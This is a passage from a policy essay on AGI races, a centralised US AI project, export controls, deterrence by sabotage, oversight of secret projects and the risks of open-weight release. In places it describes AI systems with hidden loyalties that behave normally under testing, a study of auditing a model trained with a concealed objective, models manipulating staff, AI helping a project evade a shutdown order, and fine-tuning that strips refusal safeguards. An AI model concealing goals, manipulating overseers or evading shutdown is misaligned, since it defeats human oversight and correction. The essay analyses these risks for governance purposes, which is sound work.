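| Teams | Enmity | Nobody's capability known | Own capability known | Everyone's capability known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Going from two teams to five or doubling enmity raises the risk in every case here. The risk is lowest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals', because no team learns that it is weak or that a rival is close behind. But when µ is large and teams know only their own capability, extra teams make the race safer, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against more opponents. With µ = 10 and an enmity of 1, the risk is 1.3% for two teams and 0.5% for five.

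Suppose four American companies and one Chinese developer are competing, with an enmity of 0.5 and everyone's capability known. Merging the four American companies into one lowers the risk from 67% to 42%. But if the merger also turns a commercial contest into one between states and raises enmity to 1, the risk remains 67%. A national project's effect on the relationship with China therefore matters at least as much as the number of companies it removes.

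### What the model leaves out

These results depend on several assumptions. Every team feels the same enmity towards every other, although American companies presumably fear China more than one another. A merged team draws its capability from the same range as a small one, so pooling resources brings no advantage. There is a single prize, and only the winner can cause a disaster. Each team chooses its safety level once and cannot respond to what the others do.

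*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) drops the last of these assumptions. In its model, two firms earn profits continuously, watch each other's progress and can speed up or pause at any time. The danger grows as the more advanced firm gets further ahead of what safety research can handle. When the danger is low, both firms race. At intermediate levels, they may settle into either racing or mutual restraint, and at high levels only restraint lasts. Firms might therefore slow down without a merger or a regulator if the danger is high enough and they recognise it.

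Knowledge about rivals also has a different effect here, because secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain. If firms can hide new capabilities until they release a product, one that breaks its restraint can build a bigger lead before the other notices. In the 2013 model nobody can respond to a rival, so there is no restraint for secrecy to undermine. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager found in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* that information about rivals can raise or lower risk. States compete less when they discover a wide gap, and have more reason to compete when they discover a narrow one.

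A national project would probably be more secretive than the companies it replaced. The United States and China will watch and respond to each other for years. This is closer to Fudenberg and Koh's setting than to a single race, so secrecy is more likely to hurt than help.

### Pooled compute and the lead over China

The United States already has far more compute than China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. The question is how much a merger would widen that lead.

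That depends on which chips the government pools. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, but most AI compute probably does not go to frontier AI. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI has the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, and that Anthropic probably has the equivalent of more than a million. Merging the laboratories would combine stocks like these. To get the rest, the government would have to take chips from their current users.

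Adding compute also speeds up research less than proportionately. Gan assumes that quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace of progress, in which case a merger of four equal laboratories would advance twice as fast as each did before. If the leading American company would have reached AGI in 24 months and its Chinese rival in 30, the merged project would get there in 12, and the American lead would grow from 6 months to 18.

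If China also merges its developers, with the same result, it arrives in 15 months and the American lead shrinks to 3 months. Both countries also have half as long to prepare. These dates are invented, but they illustrate Forethought's warning that a Chinese merger could leave the lead unchanged or make it smaller. If China is better at centralising, the lead would shrink further.

A merged project might not double its speed, because it would probably be more bureaucratic and less inventive than competing companies. China might also try to slow it down, for instance by blockading Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. A blockade would do heavy harm to China too, since Epoch AI estimates that it is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States. But a government that feared permanent inferiority might accept that harm.

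Extra resources also do not necessarily make a project more careful. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, modelled firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When a fixed pool is split among more firms, they devote a larger share of it to speed, which is a reason to merge them. But a merger also gives the remaining firm more resources. In the model, these extra resources always bring AGI sooner, and they can raise or lower the risk of doom depending on the size of the market.

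It is unclear whether China would follow an American merger. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing now. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and Chinese leaders do not obviously talk or act as if they mean to reach superintelligence first. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who attributes the claim that China is racing almost entirely to people and organisations associated with the United States. Public behaviour is weak evidence about a secret programme, but if this reading is right, announcing an American project as a race could lead China to start racing.

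Formal models of two states don't give a single answer either. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a state that is well ahead may pause because its position is strong, while the one behind is tempted to cut corners to catch up. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, found that if the lagging state is not very capable, or if the two states are only moderately hostile, the lagging state holds back from a risky technology until it catches up. A very long lead might therefore be safer than a moderate one. A national project could produce either kind of lead, and it might also raise hostility. Forethought guesses that racing between the two countries would intensify.

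### Guarding the weights

Theft of model weights could wipe out the lead. A single project has fewer security systems that can fail and perhaps fewer models to protect. It also has more money for security than any one company and can use the government's best specialists. Forethought expects a single project's weights to be harder to steal, other things being equal.

A project that a government calls vital to national power would probably also attract more capable attackers, possibly before its defences are ready. Some weaknesses increase with the number of staff and buildings, so one huge project could have more of them than several smaller companies. Its staff would also be harder to trust if they came from several countries. The government could instead provide or require strong security at separate companies. They might accept the expense if this were a condition of staying in a very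 profitable business.

How much a merger reduces the risk of theft depends on who the thief is. Suppose that each of four companies has a 10% chance of losing its weights in a given year, and that the thefts are independent. The chance that at least one company loses them is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%. For a criminal group that would be satisfied with any of the four models, merging the companies into one project with the same 10% risk would cut the chance of success from 34% to 10%.

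A hostile state mostly wants the best model. If its chance of stealing that model was 10% before the merger, it would still be 10% afterwards, or higher if the state tried harder. Nobody has measured the real probabilities, but Forethought reaches the same conclusion by argument. A single project would probably stop dangerous models from spreading to many groups, but whether it would make theft by China less likely is unclear.

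### Slowing rivals with export controls

A leader can also protect its position by holding others back. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and the equipment for making them. It later added high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory that AI chips need. It did this while its own companies were competing with each other, so export controls do not require a national project. But they matter more to a national project, because its whole plan depends on staying ahead.

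The restrictions on manufacturing are holding well in late 2026. Epoch AI expects the Chinese company Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia this year, and without foreign memory that figure could fall to about 1% by 2028. Epoch AI calculates that in 2028 Nvidia will have about 11 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as Huawei, down from 73 times in 2026, and that Nvidia's chips will do about nine times as much computation per gigabyte. Together, these give Nvidia an advantage of roughly a hundred to one. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of HBM, it would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output.

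The gap shows in the size of individual data centres. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia with the equivalent of about 81,000 H100s, about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

Finished chips are harder to keep out of China. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought in the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s by the end of 2025. Its middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of all the compute in the country. Some of the chips may have come through Malaysia. In 2024 and 2025 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

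The American government can also give away the advantage by loosening the controls, as it has done repeatedly. For example, it has allowed Nvidia to ship its H200 chip to China under certain conditions. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which argues for keeping the controls, estimates that if the United States exported three million H200s in 2026, China would gain more compute than it could produce until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate implies that China had the equivalent of about two million H100s at the end of 2025. An H200 has roughly the same processing power as an H100, so exports on that scale would more than double China's compute.

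The export controls prevent China from making enough chips of its own, and smuggling and permitted sales determine how far it falls behind. Even perfect enforcement would work only temporarily. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people develop superintelligence on widely available hardware.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

A state that cannot buy or make enough chips may try to steal the leader's model weights or stop the leader from finishing its project. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang proposed a deterrence scheme based on the threat of stopping the leader. They call it mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

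Under this scheme, any state that tries to gain sole control of superintelligence must expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. They might begin by spying on the project and secretly corrupting its training runs. If that failed, they could attack power supplies and, as a last resort, bomb data centres. Because each state knows this, none makes the attempt. Hendrycks and his co-authors want governments to make this deterrence more stable, for instance by spelling out which actions would provoke which response and by building data centres far from cities.

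The nuclear comparison is imperfect because deterrence threatens revenge for an attack that everybody would notice, while sabotage has to come before the rival finishes and so depends on knowing how close the rival is. Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count AI the way they count missiles, and that tests of its abilities are often wrong. A government could therefore attack a harmless project or overlook a dangerous one.

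It is also doubtful that sabotage would work or that leaders would order it. A cyberattack might cause only a delay. Bombing data centres in the United States or China would mean attacking a nuclear power over a technology that many politicians still regard as science fiction. Rendall and colleagues nevertheless think that leaders might take the risk if they saw clear signs of an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI. The United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962. The threat of an attack would therefore be most believable at the last moment, when leaders had the least time to check their information.

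A national project makes sabotage more tempting, because one successful attack could halt the whole American effort instead of just one of five companies. The project would also look like the bid for dominance that is supposed to trigger a response. But China would have a single counterpart with which to negotiate limits. On balance, merging the companies probably raises the risk of sabotage, though there is no past case to show by how much.

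### The three dangers of a race

Rendall and colleagues identify three dangers in racing to AGI. The first is being overtaken, since at most one country can win and it may not be the one that started the race. A government that sacrifices safety and good relations to come first could still lose the race.

The second danger is war, because a race could leave both sides confident of victory when neither can judge the other's AI. One side might enter a crisis without knowing that hackers had already compromised its systems. This is most likely to happen over Taiwan, which has chip factories and which China claims. But there is as much reason to doubt that leaders would go to war over AI as that they would order the bombing of data centres.

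Loss of control is the third danger and the only one without precedent in earlier arms races. Developers in a race have less time for safety research and spend less on it. They also keep secrets, which makes public debate and joint safety work harder. The least cautious developer may decide the outcome for everyone. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI systems would emerge by 2043. They treat loss of control as potentially the worst danger, because a superintelligence that people can't control could cause human extinction.

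A national project makes the country less likely to be overtaken if it actually lengthens the country's lead. It probably makes war more likely, since rivals would see it as an attempt to dominate them. Its effect on the risk of losing control of AI depends on whether the government uses any extra time for safety.

### The case for keeping the lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner used the risk of losing control of AI as an argument for racing. He wrote in 2024 that a country with a healthy lead can "cash in" part of it to work on safety during an intelligence explosion. A country two years ahead can pause for six months and still be first, but a country two months ahead cannot. A healthy lead would also let the United States negotiate international safety rules. Aschenbrenner feared above all that a dictatorship with superintelligence could make its rule permanent. He argued that if the United States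 slowed down and China did not, the dangerous technology would still be built, but a worse government would control it.

This disagreement is partly about the size of e in the race model. Someone who thinks a Chinese victory would be nearly as bad as extinction should accept a very high risk of disaster to prevent it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that officials could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control. Preventing a permanent worldwide tyranny might justify that risk, but preserving American leadership alone would not, because people can recover from losing it.

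Rendall and colleagues find several problems with Aschenbrenner's plan. It assumes that China would let the United States reach superintelligence without launching a preventive war, and would then either submit or be disarmed with acceptable losses. An American monopoly could produce a dictator at home. The plan also needs a government that wants to use its lead to improve safety, but the Trump administration speaks of "global AI dominance" and has shown little interest in whether superintelligence would do what people want.

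They propose sharing safety research instead, even with rivals. No state gains when another loses control of its AI. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing safety research would reduce the danger of losing control of AI whoever won the race, but it would not address Aschenbrenner's fear of a hostile winner whose AI is perfectly obedient.

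His argument for a lead is stronger than the argument for a merger. Even without a merger, the United States has about seven times China's compute. That ratio doesn't translate directly into months of lead, but if the lead is healthy, American companies could use some of it to work on safety now, under a limit that bound them all. A merger might lengthen the lead but make it harder to use this way. Forethought warns that a government that had set up a project to beat China could find it politically difficult to slow down at the crucial moment, however far ahead it was.

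## Who can check a state-run project

Whether a national project would use its lead to improve safety depends on who runs it and who can stop them. Competitors, customers, regulators and the courts can all now constrain an AI company to some degree. Merging the companies into one project removes the competitors and turns the government from an outside regulator into the party that needs checking.

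### How one project gathers power

Few organisations outside the frontier companies have the skill and computing power to examine a frontier model properly. If those companies merged into a single state-run project, most of the experts would work for it. Forethought warns that such a merger would leave fewer outsiders with the expertise and incentive to expose malpractice.

The project could also keep its best systems to itself. A company that holds back its strongest model for long may lose customers to a rival that sells a similar one. A project without rivals wouldn't run this risk, so its staff and the officials above them could use a system for months or years before anyone else could buy it.

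If a state-run project had a monopoly on very capable AI, everyone else would have weaker tools. Competition pushes companies to sell better products sooner, to more people and for less money. Newspapers, opposition parties and businesses would benefit from very capable AI, as governments would, and without it they would be worse at working out what the project was doing.

The project would also work more closely with the head of government. Forethought argues that a president has limited time, so fewer projects would mean closer ties with each. The project would gain access to public money and other state resources, and the executive would gain the most capable AI in the country, which would leave each less able to restrain the other.

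How much a merger would add to the concentration of power depends on what would have happened without it. If one company were about to pull far ahead of the rest, power would concentrate anyway. With several projects, more groups of executives might misuse a powerful system, but each group would face others with comparable systems, unlike the leaders of a single project.

### The need for other people's help

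Anyone who seizes a state needs many people to cooperate. In March 1920 Wolfgang Kapp and rebel troops took Berlin and declared a new German government. Senior civil servants refused to work for him, the central bank would not give him money, and a general strike shut down the city. Kapp gave up after four days.

Soldiers and officials can check a leader's power by refusing an order, leaking it or carrying it out slowly. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that advanced AI could remove this check. If AI systems did the work of soldiers and officials, a leader would need only the few people who control those systems. Strikes would also matter less if machines could keep the economy running.

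The three researchers describe several ways people could use AI to seize power. Leaders could replace their staff with AI systems that are openly loyal to them. A small group could have exclusive access to AI abilities, such as military planning or hacking, that used to require a large organisation. Or someone could give AI systems a hidden loyalty, so that they behave normally in tests and everyday work but serve one person or group at a critical moment.

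A hidden loyalty is more dangerous in a monopoly. If ministries and armed forces all used one family of models, they would all be exposed to the same flaw. With several suppliers, a plotter would have to corrupt models from more than one or risk resistance from systems he did not control.

Auditors' chances of finding a hidden loyalty seem to depend heavily on how much access they have. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a concealed aim and challenged four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only query the model, failed. The concealed aim was not loyalty to a person, and a determined insider might hide such a loyalty better. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that auditors would uncover a real plot, but better evidence that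 they would fail if the project only let them query the finished model.

Developers could restore part of the old check by training AI systems to refuse plainly unlawful orders, as a conscientious officer would. But in a single project, the people who decide what the model refuses may be the same people its refusals are meant to restrain. The Pentagon has already tried to make one supplier, Anthropic, drop its limits on military use.

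Governments still rely on people for most of this work, so the argument concerns systems more capable than today's. It also depends on leaders being willing to try. But a constitution is supposed to protect people under bad leaders as well as good ones, and a project could not easily add that protection once its systems had made other people's consent unnecessary.

### What Congress and Truman knew about the bomb

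Elected representatives had very little control over the Manhattan Project. Congressional leaders hid its funding in spending bills and told other members that the money was for the war and should not be questioned, according to the National Constitution Center's *On this day FDR approves funding the Manhattan Project*. In 1944 Congress authorised $800 million, roughly $12 billion in today's money, through an innocuous clause. Only eight legislators knew what the money was for, according to Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*.

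The War Department told some members of Congress about the Manhattan Project. The under secretary of war, Patterson (1945), recalled in a memorandum that the Speaker of the House and other leaders had heard about it about a year earlier. A House subcommittee knew of it "in a general way" from secret sessions, and General George Marshall, the army's chief of staff, had testified off the record. Members had also heard a good deal from their constituents, which is not surprising for a project that employed well over 100,000 people. An AI project that had automated its own research would need far fewer people, so members would hear less about it from constituents.

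Harry Truman's experience shows how little a senior politician could find out. As a senator, he investigated the project's expenses until the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, persuaded him to stop. Bostrom notes that even as vice president Truman did not know of the project. He became president on 12 April 1945, when Franklin Roosevelt died. Stimson mentioned the project to him soon afterwards, but waited until 24 April to ask, in his *Letter from Henry Stimson to Truman* (1945), for a proper talk about "a highly secret matter".

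They met the next day with General Leslie Groves, who ran the project. Two days before the meeting, Groves had estimated the force of each bomb at 5,000 to 20,000 tons of TNT (*Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson*, 1945). The meeting lasted 45 minutes at most, and Wellerstein finds it hard to imagine that anyone could absorb so much new and surprising information in that time (*The Most Awful Responsibility*). A little over three months later, the United States dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima.

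Elected politicians had formal authority over the Manhattan Project throughout, since the president could stop it and Congress could refuse to fund it. But Truman inherited an atomic bomb that was nearly ready and depended on its builders for advice. Most members of Congress could not object because they did not know the project existed.

The scientists had little say either. In 1945 the government set up the Interim Committee, a civilian body, to advise the president on atomic energy. Four physicists advised the committee, but they were not full members and their recommendations were not binding (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025, *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*). Other scientists on the project disagreed with these four about using the bomb on Japan and said so in the Franck Report and the Szilard petition, but neither document changed the decision.

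Regular oversight came after the war, when the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 moved the programme from the army to a civilian commission. The act also created a joint committee of Congress, with nine members from each chamber, and required the commission to keep the committee "fully and currently informed". The committee did much of its work in secret and had real power over the commission. It also became a keen promoter of nuclear energy, and Congress abolished it in 1977.

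The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy is a good precedent for a national AI project because it shows that legislators can oversee secret work when the law requires its managers to report to them. But Congress created the committee a year after Hiroshima, and a similar delay with AI could give a project's leaders time to make themselves very hard to remove.

### Seven safety features

Hastings-Woodhouse assumes a single US project and proposes seven ways to make it safer, drawing on semi-structured interviews with experts in AI safety and governance. Her paper does not give the number of experts, their names or the questions, so it is not evidence of how widely experts agree with her proposals. The proposals mainly address loss of control and misuse. Concentration of power is outside the paper's scope, and the proposals would not necessarily constrain the project's own leaders.

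| Feature | What it requires | Who could switch it off |
|---|---|---|
| Information escalation | Technical teams report at regular intervals, after set increases in compute and whenever a model shows a listed ability. Staff have an emergency line and a channel for dissent. | Leaders who ignore reports or punish the people who make them |
| Pause protocols | Any technical worker can stop a training run. It resumes only after the team has shown that this is safe. | Leaders who overrule or remove the people responsible for pauses |
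| Board oversight | Civilian experts approve or block major steps, with powers from an act of Congress. | The president, through appointments and dismissals, or Congress, by changing the law |
| Audit and risk monitoring | One team tests whether the safety work is effective, and another estimates the probability of catastrophe at each stage. | Whoever appoints the teams and controls their access |
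| Intelligence and scenario planning | Analysts who are separate from the developers track rivals and plan for crises, including a coup from inside the project. | The defence secretary, if the office is in that department |
| Verification project | A national laboratory develops ways to check compliance with a future treaty. | The energy secretary, or Congress by withdrawing the money |
| Automated research plan | The board approves limits on the authority of AI researchers and on how much they may speed up the work. | Leaders who exceed the limits without telling the board |

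The most detailed procedure is the one for pauses. A worker who sees an extreme and imminent danger tells a designated colleague, who carries out the pause. This colleague has no contact with the model while on duty, in case it has learned to manipulate people. The worker might have to send a written justification to the audit and risk teams within an hour. If they find it credible, it goes to the board and a senior official within several more hours, and the board decides whether to resume.

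Hastings-Woodhouse admits that a saboteur could misuse the power to halt a run immediately. The project could instead let workers request a pause, which the audit team would review quickly. She prefers an immediate halt because nobody can rule out an AI system getting out of control within hours or even minutes, and a false alarm would do little harm if longer pauses need approval from above. An immediate halt seems right for accidents, but it would not help much if the project's leaders were the danger, because they could restart the run.

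The plan has checkpoints before and after the main phase of training, before the project uses the model internally, and before the model gets access to new systems or data. At each one, the technical team must present evidence that going ahead is safe, and the board must agree by a supermajority. Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that nobody can yet make a full safety case for models much more advanced than those of 2025. Applying the rule strictly would therefore mean long pauses, and a government that had started the project to beat China would be tempted to relax it.

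The AI board would be the part of the proposal most independent of the project's managers. It is modeled on the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which has up to five members, no more than three of them from one party. The president nominates them and the Senate confirms them. The Department of Energy must respond to that board's advice but may reject it, whereas the AI board's decisions would bind the project. To limit the AI board's power, Hastings-Woodhouse would confine it to technical safety and leave strategy to others.

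But a president who can dismiss board members can get the vote he wants. In June 2025 Donald Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Hastings-Woodhouse offers as another model. The board would be independent only if Congress protected its members from dismissal and the courts upheld that protection.

Speed also makes a project harder to check. If AI researchers made development 30 times faster, people might need to spend at least 30 times as many hours reviewing it. Bostrom compares fast AI development to a military campaign, in which commanders must use their own judgement because regulations cannot keep up. The faster the work goes, the more depends on the character of whoever is in charge, so a hard limit on the speed-up matters for accountability as well as safety.

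### Committees, inspectors and auditors

Congress has the strongest existing power over a state-run project because it can refuse to pay for it. Its committees can also demand documents and testimony. But the majority party controls both powers, and it may not want to embarrass a president of its own. Congressional leaders can also agree to keep their colleagues uninformed, as they did when funding the Manhattan Project in 1944.

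Inspectors general within the executive branch audit government departments and investigate complaints. Under a 1978 law, they can see agency records, demand information and hear from whistleblowers. If the AI project were a defence contract, the Pentagon's inspector general could examine it. The defence secretary would have to send the findings to Congress twice a year, and the public would see them within 60 days, except for material that could harm national security.

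The defence secretary can stop an inspector general's investigation on national security grounds, but Congress must be told. The president can also remove the inspector general. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general without giving Congress the notice the law requires. That September, a federal judge ruled that he had broken the law, but did not order him to reinstate them.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits spending for Congress, is harder to silence because only Congress can remove its head. It reported on Operation Warp Speed, the government's crash programme for Covid-19 vaccines, in early 2021, while the programme was still under way. Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that either the office or the inspectors have the technical knowledge to test an AGI project's safety work. She suggests a special inspector general with expert staff, like the one that monitored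 reconstruction in Afghanistan. A president might still be able to dismiss the inspector.

### Courts and whistleblowers

A court can check a state-run project only if someone with the right to sue brings a case. A separate company such as Anthropic can sue the government, but a laboratory inside a state project could not, and outsiders would struggle to prove that a secret system had harmed them.

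The government can also keep evidence from a court. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the widows of three civilians killed in a military plane crash asked for the accident report. The Supreme Court let the government withhold it because the plane was testing secret equipment. When relatives obtained the report decades later, they found evidence of poor maintenance and little about the equipment.

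Whistleblowers can expose some of what this secrecy hides, but the law protects them only partially. Federal law protects contractors' employees who report "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". A scientist who thinks a model has a 5% chance of escaping human control might not be able to show that the danger is specific. One proposal that Hastings-Woodhouse discusses would protect anyone who reasonably believes that speaking out makes a catastrophe less likely. She also reports that, according to the government's Office of Special Counsel, nobody has tested whether existing law covers the use of an official dissent channel.

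Her preferred channel for complaints is modelled on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's. A panel of three, preferably experts from outside the complainant's chain of command, reviews each case. A colleague can speak for the complainant, who stays anonymous and can appeal. This would help if managers wanted to hear bad news. But the executive could take away a complainant's security clearance, and that decision is hard to contest. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, lost his clearance in 1954 after opposing a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. The government annulled that decision in 2022, long after his death.

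### A project that only trains models

Forethought suggests limiting what the project can do with its power by restricting its right to make money, buy advertising, invest in media companies or lobby politicians. A project with no income of its own would have to keep asking Congress for money, which would preserve the legislature's strongest check. The project could also be required to sell cheap access to its models so that other people did not fall too far behind.

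In Forethought's most ambitious design, the state project would limit itself to doing the first, most expensive phase of training and testing the model for catastrophic dangers. It would then give several private companies access to models close to its best, which they would adapt for particular uses and compete to sell. There would be no domestic race in training, because only one organisation in the country would be developing the most advanced models, but the public would still have a choice of suppliers.

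The companies would also act as a check, because they would study the models closely and could expose a hidden loyalty. If each company had a 30% chance of finding one, five companies working independently would all miss it only 17% of the time (0.7⁵). The benefit would be smaller if they all used the same methods, or if the project let them adapt the models without seeing the weights or training data.

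This design has a serious gap. To judge how dangerous a model is, the project has to adapt it for demanding work, including AI research. The project would therefore have the country's most capable AI systems for research before anyone else, even if it could not sell them. Banning it from other activities would not prevent its leaders from secretly using those systems to improve the next model or gain political influence. To detect this, outside monitors would have to see how the project used its own computers.

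The government could also cancel the arrangement, delay access, favour a friendly company or declare the newest model too dangerous to share. Forethought recognises that all such limits have this weakness. Competing companies sell their products to survive, but a monopoly would do so because of a policy, which is easier to reverse. A law would be harder to reverse than an executive order, but the companies would still depend on the project for every new model.

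### Voters and shareholders

The democratic case for a state project is strong despite these weaknesses. Voters can remove the people in charge, and the Constitution's protections of free speech and fair procedure bind the government but mostly not private companies. A state project would also start with committees, inspectors and auditors that already exist.

Company boards are a weak alternative. They answer mainly to shareholders, who may care more about profit than public safety, and a founder with special voting shares can control the board. Even a board with a public mission can be unable to enforce its decisions. OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days.

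Bostrom sees more value in private ownership. Laws on property, investors' rights and corporate governance are long established in civilian life, so they may withstand a power grab better than rules invented for AGI. Owners also have the money and the motive to fight a government in court. But these laws protect owners first, and the public only when its interests coincide with the owners'.

Secrecy is the main problem with the democratic case. Voters cannot punish a decision they do not know about, and committees, courts and inspectors all need information that the executive can classify. Some secrecy is necessary, because publishing the project's methods could help a thief or a rival state, but the officials who decide what must stay secret may also have mistakes to hide. Elections every few years are also slow compared with the pace of AI development, and people in other countries cannot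 vote in them.

A state project could still be more accountable than a private company if Congress set up oversight before the merger and assigned it to people the project's leaders could not dismiss. Outside auditors have no right to the evidence under today's voluntary arrangements, but a law could give that right to a board, a committee and an inspector.

### Enforceable duties and goodwill

Outsiders could hold the project to any duty if they can see a breach and punish it. They could require it to account for its spending, because Congress can cut off its funding. They could require it to get the board's approval before a large training run, because such a run needs an enormous data centre that is hard to hide from inspectors. They could also require it to open its records to a committee with security clearances and to auditors who bring their own experts. None of these duties requires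 showing technical secrets to the public.

Other duties would depend on goodwill because only the project's staff could tell whether it was meeting them. They include reporting a dangerous ability as soon as it appears, testing honestly for hidden loyalties and not using the best models for private or political ends. Congress could make some of these duties enforceable by giving independent auditors the weights, the training records and enough compute to run their own tests.

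The project's duty to stop when told to is the hardest to enforce. Early on, a president, a board or Congress could cut off its money and electricity. Later, its leaders might have AI systems that helped them evade the order or act without the cooperation of other officials. Forethought has not seen a plan that seems nearly robust enough to stop a centralised project from ignoring its checks once it had that much power. Such a plan would probably require someone outside the project to have comparable AI, whether rival companies, an independent public body or everyone, through open weights.

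## What open release distributes and what it cannot take back

A developer makes a model open by putting its weights on a public site such as Hugging Face. Users can then run the model on their own machines without sending data to the developer, and adapt it by fine-tuning (training it further on new examples). They pay only for the computation, and nobody else can change their copy or take it away.

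Release also ends most of the developer's control over misuse. A company that keeps its weights can monitor requests, ban users, repair a broken safeguard and withdraw the model. The AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models for the British government, points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that developers permanently lose these options once the weights are public. The main safeguard left is the model's training to refuse harmful requests, and people who have the weights can often undo it easily, or even by accident. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, cite research in which harmless-looking fine-tuning weakened a model's safeguards and standard tests often missed the change. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI locked away the weights of the model that had driven most of it, which no developer could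 do with a published model.

### Weights, code, data and science

Many models that developers call "open" come with little information about how to build them. Developers often withhold the training code and data needed to rebuild a model. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, defines open-source AI more strictly than these developers do. It requires open licences for the weights, the code, and either the data or a sufficiently detailed description of it. Open science means publishing methods and findings, which helps a competent rival train a similar model.

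Most developers of open language models build them with little outside help and then release them, according to *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (Linåker, Osborne and colleagues, 2025). Exceptions include the BigScience Workshop, in which more than 1,000 people from 66 nations built the BLOOM model on a French public supercomputer. But open release usually lets more people use a model while a company still chooses what to train and when to publish. The people affected therefore have hardly more say than under the company-led baseline.

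In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom expected openness to do mostly good in the short run, because more people could use existing technology cheaply. In the long run, he thought openness about code and science could leave several developers closely matched just as AI became very powerful, so none could slow down for safety without losing the race. He thought openness about safety techniques and about a developer's goals was probably good in both periods.

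The race model Bostrom published with Armstrong and Shulman supports the long-run worry. Publishing weights probably reduces a leader's advantage less than publishing methods would, since weights alone do not show a rival how to train the next model. But rivals can still study the model and learn from its output.

### What an open model adds to existing dangers

The marginal risk of an open release is the danger it adds beyond what people could already do. A criminal who gets help from an open model might have got the same help from a search engine or a closed model. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues set out a way to assess marginal risk in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). An assessor specifies the threat, then works out how serious it already is without open models and how well existing defences handle it. The assessor then looks for evidence that open models make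 the threat worse, considers how hard the added risk would be to defend against, and states the remaining uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues found too little research at the time to establish the marginal risk for either cyber-attacks or biological weapons.

The test is sensible, but its result depends on the baseline. ExploitBench, a benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, measures how far a model can get in turning 41 recent flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports scores of 24% for GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and 32% for Kimi K3, which another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, released a month later. (CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is AISI's American counterpart.) Measured against GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 adds little. A regulator who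 compared every new model with the last one could approve many small steps that add up to a big difference. Keeping the same baseline for several years would be better.

Comparing an open model with a closed one of equal skill is also difficult because the open model's main addition may be privacy. Saxe worries, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, that criminals will manage teams of hacking agents through every stage of a break-in. Anthropic was able to document attackers using its model, Claude, in this way because they were using its service. It would have no such records of a model running on a criminal's own machines.

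### Evidence on cyber-attacks

The most important open release so far is GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced in August 2026. Anthropic tested it against Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had kept from the public since April because of its hacking ability. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, according to *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026). Anthropic's researchers also used a smaller version of GLM-5.3 and public information about two known flaws to produce a working attack on Chrome for $20.40. It took eight hours of machine work and 20 minutes of attention from human specialists.

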